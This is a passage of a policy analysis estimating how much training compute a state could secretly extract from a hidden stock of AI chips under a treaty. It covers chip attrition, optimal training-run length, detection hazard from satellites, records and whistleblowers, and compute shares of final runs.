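Wen and colleagues count more than 100 replaceable parts in a server, and losing one can stop all eight of its GPUs. Power supplies and cooling seldom fail in the published records. Power supplies caused 3 of the 419 unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run, and cooling caused 2 of 678 in Meta's later job. But a cooling failure can overheat many chips at once. Network links fail more often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that 0.057% of the links between servers and switches at Alibaba fail each month. At that rate, 10,000 chips with one link each would have about 70 link failures a year.

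A state could probably still buy power supplies, fans and cables under a treaty that restricts AI chips, because ordinary servers use similar ones. High-bandwidth memory is harder to replace because it is in the same package as the processor. A lasting defect in the memory usually makes the whole chip unusable.

The state can also take parts from dead servers. Amazon similarly tests and repairs used server cards and sends them back to its data centers. Moving GPUs between servers matters even more. At 9% annual attrition, 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers would fall to about 7,600 after three years. If the failures were spread at random, only about 140 servers would still have all eight GPUs. The state could regroup the working GPUs to fill about 950 servers and use the other 300 for spare parts.

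Repair shops could fix some of the failed chips. About a dozen firms in China repair Nvidia's AI chips, and BNN Bloomberg reports that one handles up to 500 a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each. A stock of 10,000 chips with 9% annual attrition would lose about 75 a month at first. A firm of that size could inspect all of them, but nobody has published what share of chips these firms manage to fix.

### Chip-years

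If chips fail at a steady rate *a* per year, a fraction e^(−*at*) still works after *t* years. Adding up the working fraction over the whole period gives the usable chip-years from each original chip:

**chip-years per chip = (1 − e^(−*at*)) ÷ *a***

At 9% a year, three calendar years yield (1 − e^(−0.27)) ÷ 0.09 = 2.6 chip-years. The table gives the result for other rates.

| Attrition per year | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
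|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 4% | 0.98 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 9% | 0.96 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A reasonable central value for annual attrition is 4%, with 2% for an operator that has good cooling and can make repairs, and 9% for one that can repair little. A rate of 20% would take serious neglect or a bad batch of chips, but it is possible, because IBM's hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month would exceed it if every failure meant a lost chip. An inspector estimating the most a state could do should use the low rate, because assuming higher attrition makes the hidden stock look less dangerous.

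The equation should use the average number of working chips, which is the initial number multiplied by the chip-years and divided by the calendar years. In the one-year example, 9% attrition leaves an average of about 9,600 working chips and reduces the total from 9.8e25 to 9.4e25 FLOP. If the analyst has already set aside 3% of the chips as spares, these would replace about the first four months of losses, so the analyst should not deduct those losses again.

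Over three to five years, utilization affects the total more than attrition does. For a skilled team on familiar chips, lowering utilization from the central value of 35% to the low value of 25% cuts the total by 29%, while 9% annual attrition cuts it by 12% over three years and 19% over five. Attrition at that rate would take about eight years to reduce the total as much as the lower utilization does, and attrition of 30% a year would take less than two and a half.

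Wear-out could bring that point forward. If attrition were 4% a year for four years and then rose to 20% a year, fewer than four in ten chips would still work after eight years. For runs of up to about three years, ageing changes the result only slightly. Beyond four or five years, the result depends on when the chips begin to wear out, and H100s have not been in use long enough for anyone to know.

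## The longest training run worth doing

A training run of several years could be a poor use of chips, even if they last long enough to finish it. A developer that starts a three-year run today commits itself to today's methods. A rival that starts two years later, with better methods and newer chips, may finish on the same day with a better model.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a formula for when starting earlier is no longer worthwhile.

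### Deriving the formula

Suppose a developer wants the best model it can get by time *T* and has to choose a starting time *S*. Progress steadily increases what a day of training achieves, at a growth rate *g*, but each run keeps the chips and methods it starts with. A run that starts at time *S* therefore proceeds at e^(*gS*) times today's speed for a period of *T* − *S*:

**effective compute = e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)**

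Effective compute here means computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. It is highest when its derivative with respect to *S*, e^(*gS*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1], equals zero. Solving for the length of the run gives

**longest run = 1 ÷ *g***

When several things improve at once, *g* is the sum of their growth rates. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, their rate is ln 3, or 1.10, and the longest run is 0.91 years, or 11 months. Using the 200% yearly increase instead of the logarithm would wrongly give six months.

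The effect of a one-month delay shows why the formula works. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it grows by 9.6% a month. With 24 months left before the deadline, waiting a month loses 4% of the training time but gains 9.6% in efficiency, so the developer should wait. With six months left, waiting a month would lose 17% for the same gain, so the developer should have started already. The gain and the loss are equal with about 11 months left.

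A run slightly longer or shorter than the best length ends with almost as much effective compute as the best run. A run twice the length given by the formula ends with 26% less than the best run, and a run half that length ends with 18% less.

### The 2022 results and the 2025 revision

Sevilla and colleagues considered three kinds of progress, in chips, spending and algorithms. They estimated that the computing a dollar buys grew 1.32-fold a year (a continuous growth rate of 0.28) and that spending on the largest runs grew 2.8-fold a year (1.03). For algorithms, they used a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year (0.54).

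| What improves while the developer waits | Can it add chips during the run? | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | no | 3.6 years |
| Chips and spending | yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | no | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and spending | no | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | no | 6.5 months |

These are the corrected figures. Sevilla and colleagues fixed two errors in 2022 and 2023 and added the 10.2-month case in May 2026. Parts of their text still contain older results of 2.5 and 3 months.

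A developer that can add chips during a run benefits from a growing budget without waiting to start. If chips improve and spending grows, but algorithms don't improve, the rate of spending growth then has no effect on the longest run worth doing. It has some effect again if algorithms also improve, because much of the run's computation comes from chips bought late, so a later start gives up less computing time and still gets better algorithms.

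In 2025, Epoch AI updated the estimate for the case in which both chips and algorithms improve. It raised the rate of algorithmic progress it assumed from 1.7× to 3× a year, with a range of 2× to 6×, and assumed that chips improve by 1.35× a year. The longest run worth doing fell from about 15 months to 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Almost all of the change comes from the algorithms, since the new figure for chips alone would have shortened the run by only about a week and a half.

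### How long large runs have taken

The table shows some of the run lengths that Epoch AI has collected.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8e24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1e25 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 89 |
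| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7e24 | 133 |

All six models in the full list with more than 1e25 FLOP took between 89 and 104 days to train, although their compute differed by a factor of 32. Their developers trained larger models by using more or faster chips, not by training for longer. A small budget can also shorten a run. *Trinity Large* reports that Arcee AI trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 2,048 B300s in just over 30 days because it could not pay for more time.

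According to Epoch AI, the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch expects it to reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. The six largest runs show no such growth between 2023 and 2025, so reaching the limit could take longer.

Two runs in the list lasted longer than 8.6 months. OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days, and DreamerV3, another game-playing system, trained for 272 days. Both used less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

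Most runs stay within the limits in the 2022 table, but this is weak evidence for the reasoning behind them, because developers don't seem to plan this way. Across 95 past runs, the average chip had been on the market for two and a half years, and developers got about half the computing per dollar of the best chips available. A developer timing its run to get better hardware would have bought newer chips. New generations also arrive only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run usually brings no improvement. A company can also keep using its chips or rent them out after the run ends, so it has less reason to wait for the best time to buy.

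Jaime Sevilla, who heads Epoch AI, has since said that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. Sevilla still expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

A hidden project has no product to release, so the three-month training runs typical of large companies are weak evidence of how long a state would be willing to train.

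### The longest run under a treaty

A treaty that slowed progress would make long runs more attractive. Rahman applied the formula to MIRI's draft, after corresponding with its authors about how well it would work. The draft aims to stop progress in chips and algorithms completely, but Rahman assumes that it would only slow them:

| | Chips | Algorithms | Spending | Sum of growth rates | Longest run |
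|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 2.67 | 4.5 months |
| Under the treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 0.49 | 740 days |

The estimate of 4.5 months is well below Epoch AI's 8.6 because Rahman includes rising budgets and assumes that the developer cannot add chips during the run. If the developer could add chips, the equation that Sevilla and colleagues added in 2026 would give about 6.3 months at the same rates.

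Under the treaty, algorithmic progress accounts for more than four fifths of the sum of the growth rates, so the 740-day figure depends mostly on how well the treaty slows research. If the treaty held chips and spending to Rahman's rates but algorithms still improved 3× a year, the longest run would be ten months.

The example stock of 10,000 H100s would perform about 2e26 FLOP in 740 days, not counting chips that wear out, and 3.7e25 FLOP in 4.5 months.

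### The longest run on a fixed stock

Rahman's figures describe a project that could still buy slightly better chips with a slightly larger budget if it waited. A state with a fixed hidden stock can do neither. It already has all the chips it will get, and they will be no faster next year. The hardware and spending terms vanish, and only better algorithms give it a reason to wait:

**longest run on a fixed stock = 1 ÷ ln(yearly multiple for algorithms)**

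The table gives the results for several rates. These are new calculations with the 2022 formula, not figures from Epoch AI or Rahman.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Longest run | FLOP from the example stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 30 months | 2.4e26 |
| 2× | 17 months | 1.4e26 |
| 3× | 11 months | 8.9e25 |
| 6× | 6.7 months | 5.5e25 |
| 10× | 5.2 months | 4.3e25 |

Faster progress leads to a shorter run with fewer operations, but each operation achieves more, so the finished model can still be better. The rate of progress can therefore determine whether a run crosses a threshold set in FLOP. With progress of 3× a year, the run with the best result would end just short of California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP, while at 1.5× a year it would reach more than twice that. Every total in the table is far above the treaty draft's threshold of 1e24 FLOP.

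### Which rate of algorithmic progress?

Published estimates of this rate differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of about 2× to 6× a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, including post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of ability. At 60× a year, the longest run on a fixed stock would be less than three months.

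A fixed stock may gain much less from better algorithms than these figures imply, because many improvements have their full effect only when compute grows too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with individual innovations removed and measured how much more computation each needed to reach the same loss. At that scale, the innovations they tested together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

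Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that save more compute as training runs grow. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was a better split of compute between model size and amount of training text. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

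This affects the calculation because a state with a fixed stock of chips cannot keep enlarging its runs. *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same experiments to estimate progress for runs that stay at 1e23 FLOP, and gets 2.23× a year. At that rate, the longest run worth doing would be 15 months. But the average includes the Transformer, which arrived in 2017, and there might not be another invention of that size during a treaty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that gains that don't depend on scale have a growth rate of only about 0.09 a year. If a project could expect only those gains, the longest run would be 11 years, which is too long to be a practical limit.

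The evidence for such slow progress has large gaps. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude because their models had at most 29 million parameters. Their total also excludes gains from better training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the recent progress. A range of 1.5× to 3× a year seems reasonable for a project whose compute cannot grow, though the true rate could be lower or higher.

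### Does outside progress reach a secret team?

The formula also assumes that the project can use every advance as soon as it appears. Today much of this progress is available to anyone through published papers and downloadable models. A treaty that restricted research would make less of it available, and leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

A secret team could do its own research, but that would also take chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Small experiments could not have established them. A team with 10,000 chips would therefore have to take some from its main run to make much progress in its research.

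An isolated team trains worse models, but it also gains less by waiting for better algorithms, so longer runs are worth doing. If the world's algorithms improve 3× a year and the team's improve only 1.5×, the team's longest worthwhile run is 30 months instead of 11. The estimate should therefore use the rate at which the hidden team's own methods improve, which may be well below the world's rate.

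### Improvements adopted midway

This section has so far assumed that a training run keeps the algorithms it started with. Readers of *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save a run and can resume it with better methods, so it can benefit from much of the progress made after it began.

A team can switch to better training text or faster software at almost any point during a training run, but changing the number of layers or the way the model divides text into tokens is much harder, because the parameters it has already trained fit the old design.

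The formula can allow for this. Let *a* be the growth rate of improvements that require a new start and *b* the rate of those that a team can adopt during a run. The longest run then becomes

**longest run = ln(1 + *b* ÷ *a*) ÷ *b***

If total progress is 3× a year and a team can adopt half of it midway through a run, the longest run worth doing is 15 months instead of 11. If the team could adopt three quarters of it, the longest run would be 20 months.

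Progress also comes in jumps, and a team can decide whether to restart when one happens. Suppose the team is six months into a 12-month run when someone publishes a method that requires restarting. Continuing gives 12 months of training with the old method, while restarting gives six months with the new one. The new method has to be more than twice as efficient to justify a restart, or more than four times as efficient if it appears after nine months. Most of the single innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, so a team halfway through a run would rarely restart.

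### Building on an existing model

A project can build on an existing model instead of starting from scratch. OpenAI based its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. For 18 months, the gains came only from further training, mostly reinforcement learning. A project can therefore keep developing a model for much longer than the longest run the formula recommends, in a series of shorter stages that each use the latest methods.

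A state could also further train a model its own companies trained before the treaty, or one that anyone can download. The example stock would exceed the treaty draft's limit of 1e23 FLOP on further training in about nine hours.

### If there is no deadline

A state may want a model of a certain quality as soon as possible, rather than by a particular date. Sevilla and colleagues' reason for using a fixed deadline does not apply to a lone hidden project, because it depends on competition. Among many companies that start at different times, the one with the most effective compute in any quarter will be the one whose run was closest to the best length.

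A much older result shows that the formula survives anyway. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking astronomy paper from 1999, asked when to buy a computer for a long calculation. Computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months, a growth rate of 0.46 a year, so 1/*g* was 26 months. They minimized the finishing time instead of fixing a deadline. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months on current machines finishes earliest if it starts at once. For a longer one, which would take *N* months now, the best plan is to wait for

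**waiting time = (1/*g*) × ln(*N* × *g*)**

and then compute for 1/*g*, with *g* here per month. A 41-month calculation would finish about three months sooner if the astronomers first took a year off.

The same rule works for a hidden stock, with better algorithms in place of better computers. Suppose a state wants a model that would take 2e26 FLOP with today's algorithms, or about 24 months on the example stock. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the state should wait nine months and then train for 11, which would finish almost five months sooner than starting right away. If they improve only 1.5× a year, the longest run worth doing is 30 months, so the state should start the 24-month run right away.

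### Why the result is an upper bound

The formula gives the length that would maximize effective compute if progress were smooth and predictable and nothing else mattered. Most of what it leaves out favors shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues point out that uncertainty about future progress makes it unwise to commit resources for long, and that bugs can force a team to throw away months of work. A government may also want results early, and a covert project risks discovery for as long as it runs.

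A project can stop much sooner and lose relatively little effective compute. With a fixed stock of chips and 3× progress a year, a run of five and a half months takes half as long as one of 11 months and ends with 18% less effective compute. For a typical case, an analyst should therefore assume a shorter run than the formula gives.

The longest training run worth doing is an upper bound only on runs that make the best use of the chips. A state can train for longer, and the number of operations will keep growing. A worst-case estimate should use a low rate of algorithmic progress and allow for improvements adopted during the run, because both make longer runs worthwhile.

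## How the risk of detection limits run length

A covert project has another reason to keep its training run short, because each extra month gives other governments more time to find it. Detection hazard, written *h*, is the yearly rate at which inspectors or intelligence services discover projects that are still hidden. If the rate is constant, then over *t* years

**chance of staying hidden = e^(−*ht*)**

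A 30% chance of discovery within a year means that e^(−*h*) = 0.7, so *h* is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The chance of staying hidden for two years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

### Adding detection to the formula

Suppose again that a state with a fixed stock of chips wants the best model it can get by time *T* and starts training at time *S*. Assume that others can discover the project only while it is training, and that a discovered run is worth nothing. The effective compute the state can expect is the earlier product multiplied by the chance of finishing:

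**expected effective compute = e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*) × e^(−*h*(*T* − *S*))**

Here *g* is the growth rate of the project's algorithms. Starting slightly later gains from better algorithms at the rate *g* and from lower risk at the rate *h*, but loses training time at the rate 1/(*T* − *S*). The gains equal the loss when

**best run length = 1 ÷ (*g* + *h*)**

If algorithms improve 1.5× a year, a 30% yearly chance of discovery reduces the best run length from 30 months to 16. The extended formula and the 30% are illustrations, not published estimates. The table gives results for other values, and its last two columns are for the example stock of 10,000 H100s with algorithmic progress of 1.5× a year.

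| Yearly chance of discovery | Best length at 1.5× progress | Best length at 3× progress | Training FLOP | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 months | 11 months | 2.4e26 | 100% |
| 10% | 23 months | 10 months | 1.9e26 | 81% |
| 30% | 16 months | 8 months | 1.3e26 | 63% |
| 50% | 11 months | 7 months | 8.9e25 | 53% |
| 80% | 6 months | 4 months | 4.9e25 | 45% |

A state that faces a higher detection hazard trains for less time, so its chance of finishing never falls below 37% (1/e). Better detection therefore makes the hidden model smaller, but inspectors cannot count on catching the project before it finishes.

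Inspectors have especially little time when the threshold is low. At a 30% yearly chance of discovery, the example stock would have a 0.4% chance of being found before it had been used for 1e24 FLOP of training, 4% before 1e25 and 30% before 1e26. To enforce the treaty draft's limit of 1e24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find the chips before training begins.

### Changing the assumptions

The risk may begin when the state acquires the chips. If idle chips are as easy to find as running ones, a later start no longer reduces the risk, and the best length for a fixed deadline goes back to 30 months. More plausibly, idle chips carry some risk and running chips carry more. Only the difference between the two hazards then affects the best length:

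**best run length = 1 ÷ (*g* + *h* while training − *h* while idle)**

With a 10% yearly chance of discovery while idle and 30% while training, the result is 18 months.

A state without a deadline also has to weigh the risk of being detected while it waits. If a year's delay would make the result 1.5 times as large, and the yearly chance of detection is 30% whether or not the chips are running, waiting a year multiplies the expected result by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, a gain of only 5%. If the chance is 50%, waiting reduces the expected result by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), so the state would do better to start at once.

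The state also loses less from discovery if it can keep and use a partly trained model. If it keeps everything it has trained up to that point, the best run length becomes ln(1 + *h*/*g*) ÷ *h*. With 1.5× progress and a 30% chance of discovery each year, that is 21 months instead of 16.

The yearly chance of detection is uncertain, and using its average overstates the risk of discovery over several years. Suppose an analyst thinks yearly chances of 10% and 50% are equally plausible. The chance of staying hidden for three years is 73% in the first case and 13% in the second, an average of 43%. Using the average yearly chance of 30% gives 34%. The results differ because a project that has survived a year of searching is more likely to be one that is hard to find.

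### More chips or more time

A larger stock of chips finishes a given amount of training sooner but leaves more evidence. At the utilization and availability assumed in the example, 5,000 H100s would take about two years to perform 1e26 FLOP, and 20,000 would take about six months.

If the smaller stock has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, its risk over two years is 19%. The larger stock, with four times the chips, would run the same risk over its six months if its yearly chance of discovery were 34%, which is four times the hazard rate. The larger stock is therefore less likely to be found before training finishes if quadrupling the chips raises the hazard rate by less than a factor of four, and more likely if it raises the rate by more than that.

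Whether a short run on many chips is riskier than a long run on fewer depends on how the risk of detection per unit of time grows with the number of chips. That relationship probably differs between kinds of evidence. Purchase records grow roughly in proportion to the stock, while the number of people who know about the project probably grows more slowly. A site may abruptly become easier to detect by satellite once it reaches a certain size. The comparison also depends on the chance of discovery while the state gathers the chips and sets up the site, which a faster training run doesn't reduce. No public data settle these questions.

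Spreading the chips over several sites gives inspectors more places to look for evidence. If each of ten sites independently has a 5% yearly chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors find at least one in a given year is about 40%. Whether one discovery would expose the rest depends on what inspectors find at that site.

### What searches can find

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100e. The threshold comes from a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Large sites stand out mainly because of their cooling towers, which are rare on other buildings of that size. A 1 MW site's cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals and supermarkets.

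The paper acknowledges that its threshold rests on a single test with four small sites, which cannot show exactly where detection starts to fail. The threshold also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. The paper concludes that if a state is hiding its chips, inspectors cannot rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, 50 MW would power about 42,000 chips. Satellites can track construction well over months or years. In the report's two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, satellite images revealed discrepancies between company announcements and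 activity on the ground. But the images cannot show the chips inside a building, so investigators would still need other evidence to confirm a suspicion.

If the example stock were all at one site, its 12 MW would be slightly above the first threshold and far below the second, so its discovery would not be certain.

Smaller sites also have more lookalikes. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A search based on electricity use would also turn up cryptocurrency mines and factories that run around the clock. If inspectors could check 300 candidates a year in random order, they would have a 30% chance of reaching a hidden site among 1,000 candidates within a year, but only a 1.5% chance among 20,000. Tips and purchase records raise the odds by helping inspectors choose where to look first.

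### Supply records, insiders and inspections

Records can reveal missing chips before training starts. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach partly because so few companies make the chips. If inspectors track all new production, they only need to search for chips that existed before the agreement. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the US government's Blue Lantern program, which checks the buyers and users of exported military equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

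Records reveal who owns chips more often than where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings housing only 15%. Epoch AI located so few partly because it looked only for large, visible sites. Tracing ownership was easier partly because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five US companies hold more than 70% of the world's AI compute. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work will trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for, of which a stock of 10,000 would be 1%.

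Epoch AI's guess that investigators have caught a quarter of chip smuggling has to be converted into a yearly chance of detection. If that quarter came to light within two years, the chance would be about 13% a year. But investigators would often have found a shipment or a middleman without learning where the chips were running.

Insiders can reveal where the chips are. Wasil and colleagues count employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers, and propose legal protection, secure reporting channels and payment. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million. A state could stop its employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews.

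The more people work on a project, the more likely it is that someone will report it, even if each person is unlikely to. If each of 200 people independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project each year, the yearly chance of at least one report would be 18%. Nobody has measured how often people report covert AI work, and the rate would depend heavily on how safe they felt doing so.

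Inspections can turn a suspicion into proof if inspectors get access quickly. If three months pass between a credible tip and an inspection, the example stock performs another 2.5e25 FLOP. An estimate of the hazard should therefore account for the delay between suspicion and inspection.

### Secret nuclear facilities

Nuclear inspections offer the closest historical comparison. Early inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that these inspections repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Governments strengthened the inspections because Iraq had come close to building a weapon despite them. In the cases that the early inspections missed, either others discovered the weapons program or the state abandoned it before it had a weapon.

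Some of these projects stayed hidden for years. Iraq's secret enrichment program had run for most of a decade when inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria had been building a reactor for about six years when Israel bombed it in 2007. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, roughly two years after construction began. Three discoveries in about 17 years of hiding give a hazard of 0.18 per year, or a 16% chance of discovery each year. With 1.5× progress, that hazard would shorten the best training run from 30 months to 21.

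Three cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and they leave out any facility that nobody has found. Iraq's program also came to light only after a war. The IAEA can now investigate suspect sites much more easily under agreements called Additional Protocols, and it now also receives tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker reports no known major failures in the strongest system of each kind, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

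The comparison has other limits. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation, while chips give off no such signal. A nuclear program needs years of construction before it has enough material for a bomb, but chips can be used for training within months of delivery. Baker's optimism about AI treaties mostly concerns checking chips that inspectors can reach, so it is weak evidence of how quickly they would find hidden ones.

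### The AI Futures Project's view

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to progress too slowly to be an immediate danger. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that large data centers hold about 99% of the world's useful AI compute. Kokotajlo thinks a covert project using the rest would pose little threat within a couple of years but could do far more over decades. Kokotajlo argues that if so little compute could produce superintelligence in two years, the open projects could reach it in a few months.

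Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects a project with 1.5% of existing compute to need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. A project with a 30% chance of being discovered each year would have a 3% chance of staying hidden for ten years, while one with a 10% yearly chance would have a 35% chance.

A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the group as putting the chance of success in its scenario below 10%. Success there means both staying hidden and progressing fast enough, so the figure alone does not determine the detection hazard. The chance of staying hidden could be anywhere from just under 10%, if fast enough progress were certain, to 100%, if there were almost no chance of progressing fast enough.

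*Additional research for Plan A* describes "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that members of the team had different intuitions while writing the scenario. It also says that further work could improve the analysis considerably. Until someone publishes detection rates by size of site, an analyst estimating the most training a state could do should assume a low yearly chance of detection, such as 10%, and check how much the estimate changes at 30% and 50%.

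## How much of the compute goes into one model

The example has so far assumed that all the compute from the 10,000 H100s goes into a single model. Developers that have published figures put a much smaller share into one model. Before a large run, a team trains many small models to compare designs and settings. A test with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text takes about a hundredth of the full run's operations, so a few dozen tests add up to a large share of the full run. Teams also abandon some large runs that go wrong. Developers use chips to generate training text for later models, evaluate models and run them for users as well.

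The last factor in the equation accounts for all this. It should be a share of chip time, not of operations, because the equation already includes the utilization of the main run. Experiments usually have lower utilization, since chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers look for bugs. If the main run takes 10% of the chip time and everything else has half the main run's utilization, the main run performs 18% of all the operations. An analyst who put 18% into the equation would overstate the main run's compute by 80%. Shares of spending are a good substitute for shares of chip time as long as the chips cost about the same per hour.

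### What companies spend on final runs

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It based the estimate on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, and the R&D figure includes a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. The final training runs of all the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year cost roughly $500 million.

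Most of that went into one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, which is 8% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute and less than 6% of what it spent on all compute.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they went public. The table combines these results with Epoch AI's spending figures. For the two Chinese companies, the last column covers a full year rather than the period shown.

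| Company and period | R&D compute | Running models for users | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | not known |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

These percentages cover the final training runs of all released models, so the largest single run took a smaller share. They are also rough, because Denain and Wu had to convert FLOP into dollars using assumed prices and utilization rates. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, they could only narrow the cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

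Dean guessed that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs, including reinforcement learning and every attempt at a large run. The one big pretraining run that Dean had in mind, at 3e26 FLOP, would have been about 12% of the company's total compute.

The largest run's share of compute may since have fallen at the leading companies. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although it expected OpenAI's spending on R&D compute to rise to about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of it went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Yet Anthropic's chief science officer says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training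 with OpenAI's*). Epoch AI estimates that the company had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025. At the example's utilization and availability, a million H100e perform about 1e28 FLOP in a year, which is 100 times 1e26 FLOP.

Part of this gap comes from growth. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. When spending grows this fast, a model trained early in the year is small relative to the year's total. A hidden stock that cannot grow doesn't have this effect, which is one reason not to assume that it would devote the same share of compute to one model as a company does.

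### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The dispute over the cost of DeepSeek-V3 shows how much more the whole effort can take than the final training run. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. Besides pretraining, those hours include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer passages and 5,000 for all later training. DeepSeek says in the same paragraph that the total excludes earlier research and experiments.

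Many readers took it for the cost of developing the model. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, quotes the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it deceptive to price a model by its final run. CSIS agrees that the number is a poor measure of total cost, because hundreds of experiments came first, but clears DeepSeek of deceiving anyone. (CSIS also says the figure excludes post-training. It does include it, though 5,000 hours hardly change the sum.)

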